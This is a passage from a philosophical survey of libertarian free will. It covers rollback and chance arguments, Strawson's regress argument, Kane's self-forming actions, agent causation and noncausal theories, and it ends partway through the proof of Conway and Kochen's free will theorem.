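One complication is that an act can have a definite chance given what somebody else freely does. If Mary forces Alice to lie, the lie is certain given Mary's act, and it isn't free even if Mary's act has no chance of its own. The other complication is that physics gives microscopic events definite chances, conditional on measurements. If Alice's decision is nothing more than a collection of such events in her brain, her lie should have a definite chance given some measurement. A chance-incompatibilist would have to explain why her freedom depends on whether anyone makes that measurement, or deny that her decision is just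 a collection of such events. Buchak admits that it may be hard to deny this while holding that decisions have ordinary microphysical descriptions.

### Reasons that make an act more likely

Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism* (2017), agrees that Buchak has refuted the argument for P1, but thinks that libertarians have to give free acts a chance anyway. Nearly everyone in the debate believes that a free agent has to be capable of acting rationally, and a rational agent's stronger reasons generally have more influence on what the agent does. Suppose Alice judges that the reasons for honesty greatly outweigh the reasons for lying. If she is rational, the reasons for honesty should influence her much more. A libertarian cannot say that those reasons determine her answer, so Schlosser thinks that they must make honesty more likely, and an act cannot become more likely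 unless it has some likelihood.

The argument does not depend on Alice always being rational. She may judge that she ought to lie and still feel a strong pull towards the truth because of her upbringing. Her judgement and her upbringing both influence her as she decides, and Schlosser cannot see how they could do so except by making one answer more likely. Even the agent-causal libertarian Timothy O'Connor, who denies that reasons are causes, writes that recognising a reason "induces or elevates an objective propensity" to act on it.

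These probabilities need not be exact. The chance of a lie might be only "about 0.5", or simply higher than the chance of the truth. Schlosser argues that if an exact chance of 0.5 threatens freedom, then a chance of about 0.5 threatens it just as much, so the argument can do without P1 and P2:

1. Before Alice answers, lying and telling the truth each have some objective probability, exact or not.
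2. A choice that has an objective probability beforehand is not free.
3. So Alice's choice is not free.

The replays illustrate why it matters so little whether a chance has an exact value. Suppose Alice's chance of lying in every replay is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 but has no fixed value. The share of lies might then never settle on one value, as Buchak says. But in the long run it would almost certainly stay between about 0.2 and 0.5, which would hardly reassure a chance-incompatibilist.

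Schlosser says he cannot think of another way for reasons to work, though he does not claim to have proved that there is none. He thinks libertarians who deny free acts a probability need to provide one. They might say that reasons limit the options without making any of the remaining ones more likely. Alice's fears and values could exclude hanging up on her brother but leave open both the lie and the truth. But then a strong reason would be no different from a weak one as long as both options stayed open. A libertarian could say instead that a strong reason makes an act more sensible without making it more likely. But then, if Alice usually did the sensible thing, her reasons would not explain why. "Non-chance indeterminism" has the same difficulty, because it also holds that reasons shape an act without raising or lowering its chance.

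Furlong (2017), in *Libertarianism, the Rollback Argument, and the Objective Probability of Free Choices*, concludes that most libertarians should not deny that free choices have objective probabilities, because they would lose more than they would gain. He makes an exception only for some agent-causal libertarians.

Bernáth and Tőzsér argue, in the opposite direction, that anyone who believes agents directly settle what they do should deny that free acts have objective probabilities. O'Connor, for example, accepts both direct settling and objective probabilities. He writes that an objective probability of 0.8 that he will join his students at the pub "ensures nothing about what I will in fact do". On his view, the probability accounts for how often he would go if the same situation came up many times, and he settles whether he goes on each occasion.

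Bernáth and Tőzsér reply that the explanation cannot be divided up in this way. If Alice settles her answer in every replay, she also settles the whole series of answers and therefore the share of lies, so the probability has nothing left to explain. They compare this with tossing a fair coin. Two tosses can come out as heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails, and one head and one tail is the most likely combination because two of the four series contain it. But this explains the result only if it is a matter of chance which series comes up. If someone settled each toss, we could not learn what to expect by counting the possible series. They conclude that we should not believe in probabilities of free acts, since these would explain nothing.

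But an agent could settle each answer and still be more inclined to give one than the other. O'Connor could say that the probability measures how strongly Alice's reasons incline her, and that this helps to explain why she lies about as often as she does. Bernáth and Tőzsér consider a similar view, on which the probability of one option is 51 per cent, and claim that we should then expect the agent either to choose that option every time or to do nothing in particular. This seems wrong, because if we are 51 per cent confident on each occasion that someone will choose an option, and the choices are independent, we should expect the person to choose it about 51 per cent of the time. Bernáth and Tőzsér reject this calculation because they think it works only for events that are matters of chance, and that nothing under an agent's control is a matter of chance. So their argument depends on an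 assumption close to P3.

A libertarian who accepts P3 must therefore deny that free choices have objective probabilities, which makes it hard to say how reasons influence those choices.

### Does a chance remove control?

Many libertarians reject P3. Their basic reply is that an undetermined act can still be controlled. Alice had a 0.3 chance of lying, but she still lied intentionally and for a reason, and nobody forced her. If she had told the truth, she would also have done so intentionally, for a reason and without being forced.

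Schlosser partly agrees. If Alice's reasons raise the probability of her lying to 0.7 and then cause her to lie, she has control in the sense that she acts under the influence of her reasons. But he thinks she still lacks control over which of the two open options she takes. Her reasons would have been the same if she had told the truth, so they do not seem to make the difference. An agent-causal libertarian can answer that Alice herself makes the difference. Schlosser finds this answer credible but thinks it has a serious drawback, because it takes for granted the kind of control that needed explaining.

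Shabo tries to show how hard it is to separate a free act from a random outcome. Clara is again deciding whether to turn the key on the Randomizer, but this time there is a bet. If she turns the key and the red lamp lights, she doubles her money, and if the white lamp lights, she loses it. A month earlier, scientists secretly put a second device in her head. Half the time, the device works and scrambles the signals in her brain as she deliberates, making her equally likely to decide for or against turning the key. The other half of the time, it fails and Clara decides for herself, and her own deliberation also happens to leave the two decisions equally likely.

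Just before the decision, Clara's brain is in an equivalent state whether or not the device has worked. In either case one of two things happens next, and each has a probability of 0.5. Shabo then argues as follows:

1. When the device works, it is no more up to Clara whether she decides to turn the key than it is which lamp lights.
2. It is not up to her which lamp lights.
3. So when the device works, her decision is not up to her.
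4. If her decision is not up to her when the device works, it is not up to her when the device fails.
5. So even when the device fails, her decision is not up to her.

Step 4 is the most questionable. Clara bases her decision on her reasons when the device fails, but when it works she does not, or not in the same way. Her brain may be in an equivalent state in both cases, but similar things can differ because of their history, as a perfectly forged banknote differs from a real one. A libertarian can therefore say that Clara makes up her own mind only when the device fails.

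Shabo accepts that there may be this difference, but says that while it might show that the decision is hers when the device fails, it does not show that it is up to her which decision she makes. Clara had reasons to take the bet and reasons to refuse it, and acting on one set does not mean that she settled which set to act on. He says that this further control remains a mystery until libertarians can explain what it consists in.

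This is a fair demand, but P3 is the stronger claim that an act with a definite chance is never free. If a libertarian can't explain how such an act could be free, that is only evidence for P3. How strong the evidence is depends on how far we should expect control to be explainable in other terms.

Hartman, in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, thinks the usual dispute about the replays ends in a clash of intuitions. When van Inwagen imagines Alice giving different answers from the same starting point, each answer seems to him a matter of chance. Many libertarians don't have that impression. They expect the answers to vary, since that is what it means for a choice to be undetermined.

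In a 2022 blog post, Alexander Pruss argues that the replays cannot count against control in the way van Inwagen needs. If Alice did the same thing in every replay, that would be evidence against her control, and Pruss argues that a further possible result would be either neutral or evidence against it. But if some possible results of an experiment would lower our confidence in a claim, at least one other must raise it. So the result van Inwagen describes must be either neutral or evidence in favour of control.

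Van Inwagen could answer that the replays only illustrate what is already true of an undetermined choice, and are not an experiment from which we learn something new. But then the varying answers do not support P3 by themselves, because they show only that the choice was undetermined. We still need a reason to think that this removes control.

Hartman looks for a reply that does not depend on intuitions, and considers one from Molinism, the sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina's theory of how God governs the world. Molinists believe there are truths about what each possible person would freely do in every possible situation. If it is true that Alice would freely lie in this situation, she will lie in every replay, although she could have told the truth. Since her answer never varies, the replays no longer make it look like a matter of chance.

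Hartman argues that this reply fails too. The truths Molinists believe in are about complete situations, which include the whole history of the world. Countless situations differ from Alice's only in some remote and irrelevant way, such as an angel singing before the creation or a speck of dust moving differently before the Big Bang, and for each there is a separate truth about what she would do. If we watched all these Alices on a wall of screens, we would very probably see some lie and some tell the truth, though nothing relevant differed between them. Anyone troubled by the original replays would be troubled by the screens as well.

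### What ten thousand replays rule out

Jan-Felix Müller, in *A New Role for Rollbacks*, tries to support P3 without relying on the impression that Alice's answers are a matter of chance. He avoids Buchak's objection by assuming a thoroughly probabilistic world, in which Alice's lie has an exact objective chance, and asks what she can do there.

Suppose that the chance is 0.3. In 10,000 replays the average number of lies is 3,000, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is

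√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46.

The share of lies falls outside the range from 0.28 to 0.32 only if the number of lies is more than 200 away from the average, which is over four standard deviations. The probability of this is about one in 80,000. With a million replays, the number would have to be more than 43 standard deviations away, and the probability is negligible. However narrow a range we choose around 0.3, we can make the probability of falling outside it as small as we like by replaying the choice enough times.

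Müller infers that Alice is not able to make the overall share relevantly different. He then argues that she would be able to if she had the ability to act otherwise that free will requires. A designer who freely chooses the colour of every pixel in a picture, and could have chosen a different colour for each one, could have made the picture look very different. In the same way, if Alice could have answered differently in every replay, in the sense that matters for free will, she could have produced a very different share. Since she could not, Müller concludes that she lacks that ability in each replay, and therefore on the original occasion.

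(This step from single acts to a whole series is different from the transfer principle, the rule that if you have no choice about *p*, and none about *p*'s leading to *q*, you have no choice about *q*.)

The step as it stands has counterexamples. Randolph Clarke imagines someone who presses either a red or a blue button a hundred times but has to finish with sixty red presses and forty blue. This person cannot change the overall share, but can still choose freely which button to press, at least until one colour runs out. Müller replies that in such cases the limit comes from outside the individual choices. He restricts the principle to series whose features come entirely from the individual acts, as he thinks the features of Alice's replays do.

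Even so, it is hard to see how the long run limits what Alice can do on one occasion. If she changed her answer in the 5,000th replay, the share would change by 0.0001. If she told the truth in the first 500 replays, nothing would make her lie more often afterwards to compensate. Bernáth and Tőzsér mention the idea of a natural law that would correct the share, but dismiss it as absurd. The share stays close to 0.3 because of what she does in the individual replays, so it cannot prevent her from doing something else in any of them.

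Low probability is also a doubtful test of inability. Any particular series of 10,000 answers with about 3,000 lies has a probability of less than one in 10^2,600, yet Alice produces one such series. Müller avoids this problem by considering only the share of lies, not their order. But he needs a reason why a tiny probability shows that Alice cannot produce a certain share of lies when it does not show that she cannot produce a certain series.

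The comparison with the picture is also imperfect. A designer can decide to make a picture mostly red and choose each pixel accordingly, but Alice cannot plan to lie in most of the replays, because she does not know about the other replays. Someone who chose each pixel without seeing the rest could not plan a mostly red picture either, but might still choose every pixel freely. The lack of a plan may be enough to explain why how often Alice lies across the replays is not up to her, even if each answer is.

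Before the first replay, anyone who knew the state of the world and the laws could predict quite accurately the share of lies over many replays. If Alice settles each answer for herself, it may seem strange that her answers should match that prediction. Derk Pereboom raises this as an objection to agent causation, which he says would require an incredible coincidence. The match is less strange if the 0.3 share comes from Alice's own fears and values, since people who know her would expect her to act like herself.

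Müller concludes that free will requires a partly lawless world, in which some acts have no exact chance, but he does not think this is enough. Suppose that Alice's decision consists entirely of events in her brain, such as her fear and her wish to be honest, causing another event. If it was arbitrary which answer these events produced when each answer had an exact chance, it is hard to see how removing the chances would make it less arbitrary. Removing them helps, he argues, only if they were constraining something besides these events, namely Alice herself, as a cause that we cannot reduce to what happens within her.

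## The agent as the source of the act, and the regress this meets

If free will requires Alice herself to be the source of her lie, it matters how she came to be the kind of person who would tell it. Suppose she lies because she fears her brother's temper more than she values honesty. If she is not responsible for being like that, it is hard to see how she can be fully responsible for the lie. The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, develops this thought into what he calls the Basic Argument. In Alice's case it goes as follows:

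1. Alice lies because of the way she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for lying, she must be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in the respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for being that way, she must have chosen to be that way, consciously and for reasons, and have brought it about.
4. To make such a choice, she must already have had preferences and values to base it on.
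5. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, she must be ultimately responsible for those earlier preferences and values. So she must have chosen them too, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices.
7. So Alice is not ultimately responsible for lying.

Step 1 covers only acts that people do for reasons, not sneezes or twitches. Alice's lie also depended on circumstances such as her brother ringing, but her fears and values matter most when we ask whether to blame her. Step 3 requires a choice because people are not responsible for every trait they cause. Alice would not be responsible for her timidity if it were an unforeseeable side effect of a medicine she took. Step 4 holds because someone with no preferences would have no basis for choosing. Such a person might change, but any change would happen to them without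 their choosing it.

Strawson explains ultimate responsibility by appeal to heaven and hell. If we have this kind of responsibility, then it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment or eternal bliss could be a just punishment or reward for what we do. Someone can believe in such responsibility without believing in heaven or hell, and Strawson notes that many atheists have.

Under this argument, people can still change themselves. Alice might resolve to become more honest and work at it for years. But her wish to change and her success in changing would depend on what she was already like, and if we go back far enough, we reach her genes and early childhood, which she did not choose. Reincarnation would only shift the problem backwards, as Strawson remarks in an encyclopedia entry reproduced in the Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*.

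Alice would therefore have to be *causa sui*, the cause of herself. Nietzsche called this "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far" and compared it to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Some philosophers have accepted this requirement and believed that people meet it. Kant wrote that man "must make or have made himself" good or evil, since otherwise he could not be responsible for it, and Jean-Paul Sartre held that man is "responsible for what he is". Strawson suspects that such writers started out certain of their own responsibility and then worked out what it would require.

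Determinism does not appear in any of the seven steps. In a deterministic world, Alice's values result from the state of the world before she was born. In a world with objective chances, some of them may result from chance events in her brain or her upbringing, but she did not choose those either. A lawless event in her childhood would be no more her doing than one with a definite probability. Strawson calls it absurd to suppose that random factors, for which she is not responsible, could help to make her responsible for how she is. If he is right, free will of this kind does not exist in any possible world. The Basic Argument is therefore the most direct case that the concept contradicts itself, because it identifies something that free will requires and nothing could have.

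But the argument depends on the dilemma more than it seems to. In one version, Strawson says that what people intentionally do "flows necessarily from how you are". If so, his conclusion follows by the transfer principle, because Alice has no choice about her original nature or about its leading to the lie. Libertarians deny that her nature made the lie inevitable. To answer them, Strawson needs the further premise that whatever her nature left open was a matter of luck, which is close to the claim about chance in step 4 of the dilemma. Libertarians try to stop the regress here, by finding an undetermined event that is up to Alice even though she did not choose the nature she started with.

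### Chance before the decision

Two-stage models keep chance out of the decision itself. Daniel Dennett sketched one in 1978, and Alfred Mele developed another in the 1990s. On Mele's version, chance affects only which of Alice's beliefs come to mind as she deliberates. If she happens to remember the time her brother forgave her for breaking his laptop, she judges that it is best to be honest and tells the truth. Otherwise, she judges that it is best to lie, and lies. Her judgement may determine her decision.

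Mele argues that this chance takes away hardly any of Alice's control, because he limits it to beliefs whose coming to mind she would not control even if determinism were true. He also thinks it gives her something that determinism would exclude, namely that no set of events entirely outside her guarantees her decision at any time before she makes it.

But it was not up to Alice whether she remembered the laptop, and her decision followed from whether she did. By the transfer principle, the decision was not up to her either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of these models must reject this principle or something like it, although arguments that free will is incompatible with determinism often rely on it. Without the principle, it is less clear why the defenders should require any chance at all. Laura Ekstrom once defended a model of this kind but has since criticised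 it, and she now places the chance in the decision.

### Efforts of will

Kane also places it there. He accepts that people are responsible for what their characters lead them to do only if they are responsible for those characters, but he thinks that certain undetermined choices, which he calls self-forming actions, can stop the regress. An act can be free even if a person's character determines it, as long as free choices helped to form that character.

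In the introduction to *Thinking about Free Will*, a collection of his papers, van Inwagen imagines a politician who can no longer refuse a bribe if he is unlikely to get caught. A landlord bribes him to ignore an unsafe building, and four children die there in a fire. Van Inwagen blames the politician because he became corrupt through a series of free choices as a young man. Much responsibility has to depend on such earlier choices, since van Inwagen thinks that people choose freely only when they have deliberated and found no obvious answer to which reasons should prevail. On this view, someone who answers the telephone without thinking is not acting freely. Dennett thanked van Inwagen for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning that a view with this consequence refutes itself.

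Kane's best-known example of a self-forming action is a businesswoman who comes across the victim of an assault on her way to work. She believes she ought to help, but she also wants to get to work for the sake of her career. She makes an effort of will to resist the temptation to drive on. Kane holds that this effort has no exact strength, much as a quantum particle may have no exact position and momentum, and that this leaves its outcome undetermined. Whichever option she chooses, she chooses it for a reason she already had, and no one forces her. By choosing, she also makes that reason the one she most wants to act on. Kane concludes that she is ultimately responsible for her choice, whichever it is.

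To show that chance need not remove responsibility, Kane describes a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to break it. Whether the glass will break may be undetermined, but if it does, the man is responsible because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. In the same way, if the businesswoman stops to help, she has succeeded in what she was trying to do. But if she drives on, her effort has failed, so the comparison does not show that she is responsible for driving on. Kane later proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one for each choice, so that she succeeds in one of them whatever happens.

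The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with this. People often try to decide whether to help someone, but it is unclear what it would be to try to decide *to* help, and it seems irrational to try to make two incompatible choices at once. More seriously, if the man is responsible for breaking the table, it is because he freely tried to break it, so the businesswoman's efforts must be free too. Kane says that they usually are, because they reflect a character that her earlier free choices helped to form. But this can't be true of the efforts behind anyone's first self-forming action, so the regress returns.

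Mele has suggested that chance matters less at the beginning of a life. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if, until he decided, there was a chance he would snatch it. Responsibility could then grow as people's choices affect what they are likely to do later. This may be how responsibility develops, but it doesn't answer Strawson, who would ask why the boy deserves even a little credit for an outcome produced by his character and chance.

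Kane also questions the replays, arguing that if the businesswoman's effort has no exact strength, it makes no sense to say that she makes exactly the same effort twice. Critics reply that the two efforts need only be as similar as possible. Nothing before the choice would then explain why she helps in one case and drives on in the other.

Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, argues that on theories like Kane's the agent disappears just where we expect her to settle which decision she makes. Suppose the businesswoman's moral and selfish motives are equally strong, so that she is equally likely to stop or to drive on. On these theories only events cause decisions, and the relevant events are her having these motives. Those events leave both decisions possible, and nothing else about her could cause one rather than the other, so nothing about her settles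 which she makes. Pereboom thinks the same problem arises if one motive is stronger, as long as both decisions remain possible.

Mark Balaguer replies with the example of Ralph, who must choose between staying in Mayberry, where he hopes to marry, and moving to New York to play for the Giants and star on Broadway. His reasons are evenly balanced, and he just decides to move. Balaguer says that Ralph himself chooses, consciously and on purpose, and that nobody could have more control than this over such a decision. Randolph Clarke gives a related reply, that Ralph settles the matter when he makes the decision, and by making it.

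Pereboom answers that this is a different sense of "settle". A decision settles whether it occurs only in the sense that a thunderstorm settles whether there is a thunderstorm, which has nothing to do with control. If control consists in causing things, as these theories assume, something about Ralph has to cause one decision rather than the other. Balaguer shows that the decision is Ralph's own, but Shabo already granted that Clara's decision is her own, and asked what makes it up to her which decision she makes.

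### The person as a cause

Agent causation's answer to Pereboom's question is that Ralph himself settles which decision he makes. On this view, a person can cause a decision without any earlier event determining that they will, and their causing it does not consist in events within them causing it. We loosely say that things cause effects, as the sun causes sunburn, but we usually take this as shorthand for a claim about events, such as radiation reaching the skin. Defenders of agent causation deny that a claim about a person's free choice is always shorthand of this kind.

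Thomas Reid held a view of this sort in 1788. His contemporary Kant also thought of each person as an originator, but based this on a nature outside time that nobody can know anything about. In the 1960s, Roderick Chisholm revived the idea and compared people who act to the unmoved mover that Aristotle used to explain motion in the universe. O'Connor and Clarke have developed it since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is supposed to stop the regress because a person is not the kind of thing that can be an effect. Events involving Alice, such as her birth, have causes, but if we trace the causes of her lie back to Alice, there is nothing further to trace.

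Strawson considers a similar idea, that each person has a self that stands apart from their character, looks at what the character inclines them to do, and then decides. He objects that this self must also decide as it does because of the way it is, or else partly by chance, so the regress begins again. Defenders of agent causation can reply that Alice had reasons for both answers and caused one of them, and that no further fact about the way she is has to explain why she caused that one. This would stop the regress, but it makes her choice look like luck.

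Van Inwagen argues that which act an agent causes is a matter of luck. Speaks (2009) sets out the argument in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. Suppose that when Alice answers her brother, she causes one of two events in her brain, either LIE, which guarantees that she will lie, or TRUTH, which guarantees that she will tell the truth. In God's replays she sometimes causes LIE and sometimes TRUTH, so van Inwagen can apply the replay argument to these events just as he did to her answers. If it was random which event occurred, it was also random whether she lied.

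Meghan Griffith replied in 2005 that van Inwagen had mischaracterised the problem of chance, and that agent causation does much to remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one way to defend such a reply. If Alice exercises her free will by causing a decision, then a replay with LIE and a replay with TRUTH differ in how she exercises it, so the difference is not just a matter of luck. Van Inwagen's argument fails if "random" means only that nothing beforehand settles what Alice will do, because she could still settle it at the time. But the reply assumes that causing a decision is a way of controlling it, and does not explain how.

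Pereboom accepts that agent causation might provide the control that responsibility requires, but rejects it because he doesn't think it fits what physics leads us to expect. If physical laws are deterministic, an undetermined decision would change Alice's brain in ways that those laws do not predict, unless every free decision happened to agree with them. The problem remains if the laws are probabilistic. Among all the possible acts whose physical components each have a probability of about 0.32, we should expect about 32 per cent to happen over a large number of cases. With a million independent cases, the total would almost certainly be within about 2,000 of 320,000. If people settled each of these acts for themselves, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to match the probabilities so closely.

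One answer is that the choices do not match the probabilities physics gives, because physical laws do not cover free acts. In principle, we could then detect the difference by studying enough decisions, but we have no evidence of one. O'Connor could again say that the probabilities measure how strongly people's reasons incline them, but he would need to explain why the strength of their reasons always agrees with the physics of their brains. This agreement is less surprising if reasons are states of the brain, but it is then harder to say what the person adds to what the brain does.

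Clarke's version of agent causation builds the match into the laws. He also wants to improve on O'Connor's account of acting for a reason, which does not require reasons to cause anything. On O'Connor's account, Alice lies out of fear of a row if she forms the intention to lie in order to avoid one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that when we say a flash of lightning caused a fire because the brush was dry, we mean that the dryness helped to cause something. It would be odd if reasons explained acts in a completely different way.

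On Clarke's view, both the reasons and the person cause the decision. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to lie. His reasons for lying and his reasons for honesty each have some probability of causing the corresponding decision, but it is a law of nature that neither decision happens unless Leo himself also causes it. If this is possible, his choices cannot depart from the probabilities, so there is no coincidence to explain. But if the reasons had the same probabilities and caused decisions without the person also causing them, people would make the same decisions equally often. The only difference would be who or what settled the decisions, and we could not detect it from any record of people's behaviour.

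Some philosophers try to make agent causation less strange by arguing that all causation is ultimately causation by things, including electrons and oak trees. If so, people are not an exception to how nature works. However, an electron might then also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and almost nobody thinks electrons have free will. The difference between Alice and an electron would have to be that Alice acts for a purpose.

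Pereboom doubts that anyone has free will, but for a different reason from Strawson. If his objection to agent causation succeeds, it shows that agent causation is very unlikely to exist in our world, but not that the idea contradicts itself. In a world whose laws left room for agent causes, they would not require coincidences.

### Acts without causes

Other libertarians think that free will does not depend on what causes an act. Carl Ginet holds that free acts have no cause. On his view, a simple act is free if it is uncaused, it is some person's act, and it has an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the person as if she is directly making it happen. Ginet says "as if" because he does not believe that people literally cause their acts. Hugh McCann instead claims that acts are spontaneous and intentional by nature. Both positions resemble Carneades' view that a voluntary movement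 needs no external, earlier cause. On such views, nothing settles whether Alice lies except her act of lying.

An objection to Ginet is that, as he admits, scientists might produce an event with an actish quality by stimulating someone's brain. The person would feel that she was making it happen, but it would not be her doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same could be true of an event that is intentional by its nature. McCann therefore has to distinguish real acts from such events by their spontaneity, which he says cannot be explained in terms of anything else.

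These theories also need to explain how people can act for reasons that do not cause their acts. Suppose a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. She wants the glasses, and she also wants to wake him for his company, but she knows that he needs to sleep. She goes in. According to Ginet, she goes in to get her glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends her going in to satisfy that desire. If she has no such intention about her desire for company, she does not go in to wake him.

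But suppose that her desire for the glasses has no influence on what she does, and that her desire for company moves her instead. She then seems to be deceiving herself about why she goes in. We can easily say this if the reason she acts for must be one that moves her, but it is much harder to say if reasons do not cause acts. Ginet's account also leads to a regress of its own. The woman presumably formed her intention for a reason, and to explain this in the same way we would need a further intention about the first one.

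Everyday acts seem to have causes, too. If Tony buys a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to, and would have bought a carrot cake if she had asked for that, her request looks like a cause. If free acts cannot have causes, we rarely act freely. Pereboom adds that Ginet's free agents still make their acts happen and make a difference to when they happen, which sounds like causing them.

Even if Ginet is right that reasons need not be causes, this does not answer the Basic Argument. Step 1 is that Alice lies *because* of the way she is, and a noncausal explanation in terms of her reasons would make that true. Her fear of a row would still be a reason she did not choose to have.

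### Does responsibility have to be ultimate?

Even if none of these theories stops the regress, one can still deny that responsibility requires people to have made themselves. Strawson agrees that step 2 is the one to reject, since "responsible" can have many meanings. A compatibilist can say that Alice is responsible for lying if she was not acting under a threat, a compulsion or hypnosis, however she came to be the way she is. Many compatibilists admit that nobody has ultimate responsibility, but see no point in worrying about lacking something impossible.

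Strawson answers that ultimate responsibility is the kind most people believe in. Suppose you are on your way to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note, and someone outside the shop is collecting for Oxfam. It seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you. Strawson says that this feeling survives even in someone who accepts the Basic Argument. In the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says that philosophers can prove "with complete certainty" that ultimate responsibility is impossible, but that he can't really accept this himself. In fifteen years of discussing the argument with students, he met only two who rejected it. Both thought that we know too little to rule out some kind of responsibility that we do not understand.

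But the Oxfam case is evidence that people feel free, not that they believe they created themselves. In the Information Philosopher's text of the encyclopedia entry, Strawson admits that nearly everyone who believes in this strong kind of free will does so without consciously thinking that it requires self-creation. He also describes a strong tendency to think that being fully aware of oneself as facing a choice is enough for responsibility, whatever the origins of one's character, and he calls this a mistake. But if this thought is part of what people mean by responsibility, step 2 conflicts with the ordinary concept, and he cannot rely on that concept to support it.

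His other argument for step 2 is about fairness. He thinks that if Alice's act results entirely from a nature she is not responsible for, punishing her for it is exactly as just as punishing her for the colour of her hair. A critic can reply that Alice could have thought about whether to lie, and knowing that her brother would mind might have changed her decision, whereas thinking can't change the natural colour of her hair. Whether this difference is enough to make blame fair is a moral question that logic alone doesn't settle.

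Michaelides (2024), in *Is Libertarian Free Will an Inescapably Incoherent Concept?*, a doctoral thesis, tests libertarian theories by standards that he takes from libertarians' own aims. There are six:

1. Free will exists and is incompatible with determinism.
2. The theory includes indeterminism.
3. The agent is free to act otherwise, whatever the past and the laws.
4. Decisions are neither fully determined nor arbitrary, and the agent controls them.
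5. The agent can be the cause of herself without a regress.
6. The theory does not depend on obscure kinds of agency or causation.

He finds that Kane's theory fails the fourth and fifth standards, and that Ginet's and O'Connor's theories fail the sixth as well. Three theories by scientists do no better. Michaelides calls the underlying problem the "Catch-22 of Libertarianism". If a theory makes decisions depend on the agent's character, it faces the regress. If it adds a break in the chain of causes to stop the regress, the decisions look arbitrary.

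This is a useful description of the difficulty, but it does not prove incoherence. A theory can be obscure without contradicting itself, so one that fails the sixth standard is not necessarily incoherent. The failure of six theories also does not show that every other theory must fail. The fifth standard requires self-causation, which a libertarian who rejects step 2 of the Basic Argument does not need.

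Michaelides concludes that indeterminism is the source of the trouble and that free will is possible without it. He argues that removing indeterminism from Kane's theory leaves its account of deciding unchanged. The businesswoman still considers both options, chooses one, and recognises the result as what she was trying to do. He calls himself an "irrelevantist" because he thinks neither determinism nor indeterminism matters to free will.

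But Kane included indeterminism so that the businesswoman could choose differently given exactly the same past and laws, which she cannot do in a deterministic world. Michaelides claims that his revised theory still meets the third standard, but only by adopting David Lewis's interpretation of "could have done otherwise". On this interpretation, she could have acted differently, although if she had, the past or the laws would have been slightly different. Most libertarians mean something stronger. The fourth standard also requires that decisions not be fully determined, and in a deterministic world they all are. So his theory may be a good account of responsibility, but it does not achieve what libertarians wanted.

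Michaelides's answer to the regress is more promising. He borrows it from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that children contribute to their own characters from the beginning, and contribute more as they grow. On this view, there is no moment when a finished self first appears and must already have created itself. Michaelides therefore distinguishes the strong demand that people be responsible for everything that was sufficient to cause their acts from the weak demand that they be responsible for forming the will from which they act. He thinks only the strong demand leads to an impossible regress, and that nobody has to accept it.

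Dennett makes a similar point by comparing responsibility to the evolution of mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so it might seem that there have never been any. The mistake is to expect a sharp line between mammals and their non-mammal ancestors. Responsibility could also develop gradually, from a baby who has none to an adult who has a great deal.

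Strawson could answer that an animal can be a mammal without having made itself one, whereas people can be ultimately responsible only if they made themselves the way they are. A gradual process that begins with an unchosen nature cannot meet that condition. This seems right about ultimate responsibility as he defines it. But we blame an adult more than a five-year-old for the same lie, and we can do so without supposing that either chose the nature they were born with.

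## Two proposals from physics for events that are neither determined nor random

Libertarians who appeal to efforts of will or agent causes want to explain how a person could control an undetermined act. Two proposals from physics aim instead to show that some events are neither determined nor random. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen, in *The Free Will Theorem* (2006), argue that this is true of how certain particles respond to measurement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), suggests that human decisions might also be neither determined nor random, if the brain amplifies a special kind of quantum event.

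If either proposal is right, an event can be undetermined without being a matter of chance, contrary to step 3 of the dilemma. But the same would be true of the particle on Norton's dome, and nobody controls when it slides off. So we also need to ask whether each proposal gives anyone control over an act or only prevents other people from predicting it.

### The free will theorem

The theorem concerns a type of particle that physicists call spin 1. An experimenter can choose a direction and measure a quantity called the particle's squared spin in that direction. The result is always 0 or 1, and it appears as a spot in one of two places on a screen. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, make three assumptions about such measurements:

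- **SPIN.** If an experimenter measures the squared spin in three directions at right angles to one another, two of the results are 1 and the other is 0.
- **TWIN.** Physicists can prepare two of these particles so that, however far apart they are, measuring both in the same direction gives the same result.
- **MIN.** Suppose that Ann, on Earth, measures one twin in three perpendicular directions, and Ben, on Mars, measures the other in a single direction. They do so at so nearly the same time that light could not travel from either measurement to the other. Then each can freely choose any of the available directions, and neither's result depends on the other's choice.

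SPIN and TWIN follow from quantum mechanics, while MIN rests on relativity. When two events are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which came first. For some observers, Ann's spots appear on her screen before Ben has chosen a direction, so her results cannot depend on his choice unless the future can affect the past. For others, Ben's spot appears before Ann has chosen, so his result likewise cannot depend on her choice. The 2006 version of the theorem assumed instead that information cannot travel faster than some maximum speed. Critics asked what counted as information, a question that does not arise with MIN.

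The proof supposes that earlier events do settle the results, and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that Ben's choice of direction and the rest of what has happened earlier together settle his result. If we hold the rest fixed, he would get a definite result, 0 or 1, in each direction he might choose. By MIN, these results do not depend on what Ann chooses.
2. Suppose the same about Ann. For each set of three perpendicular directions she might choose, she would get three definite results, which do not depend on what Ben chooses.
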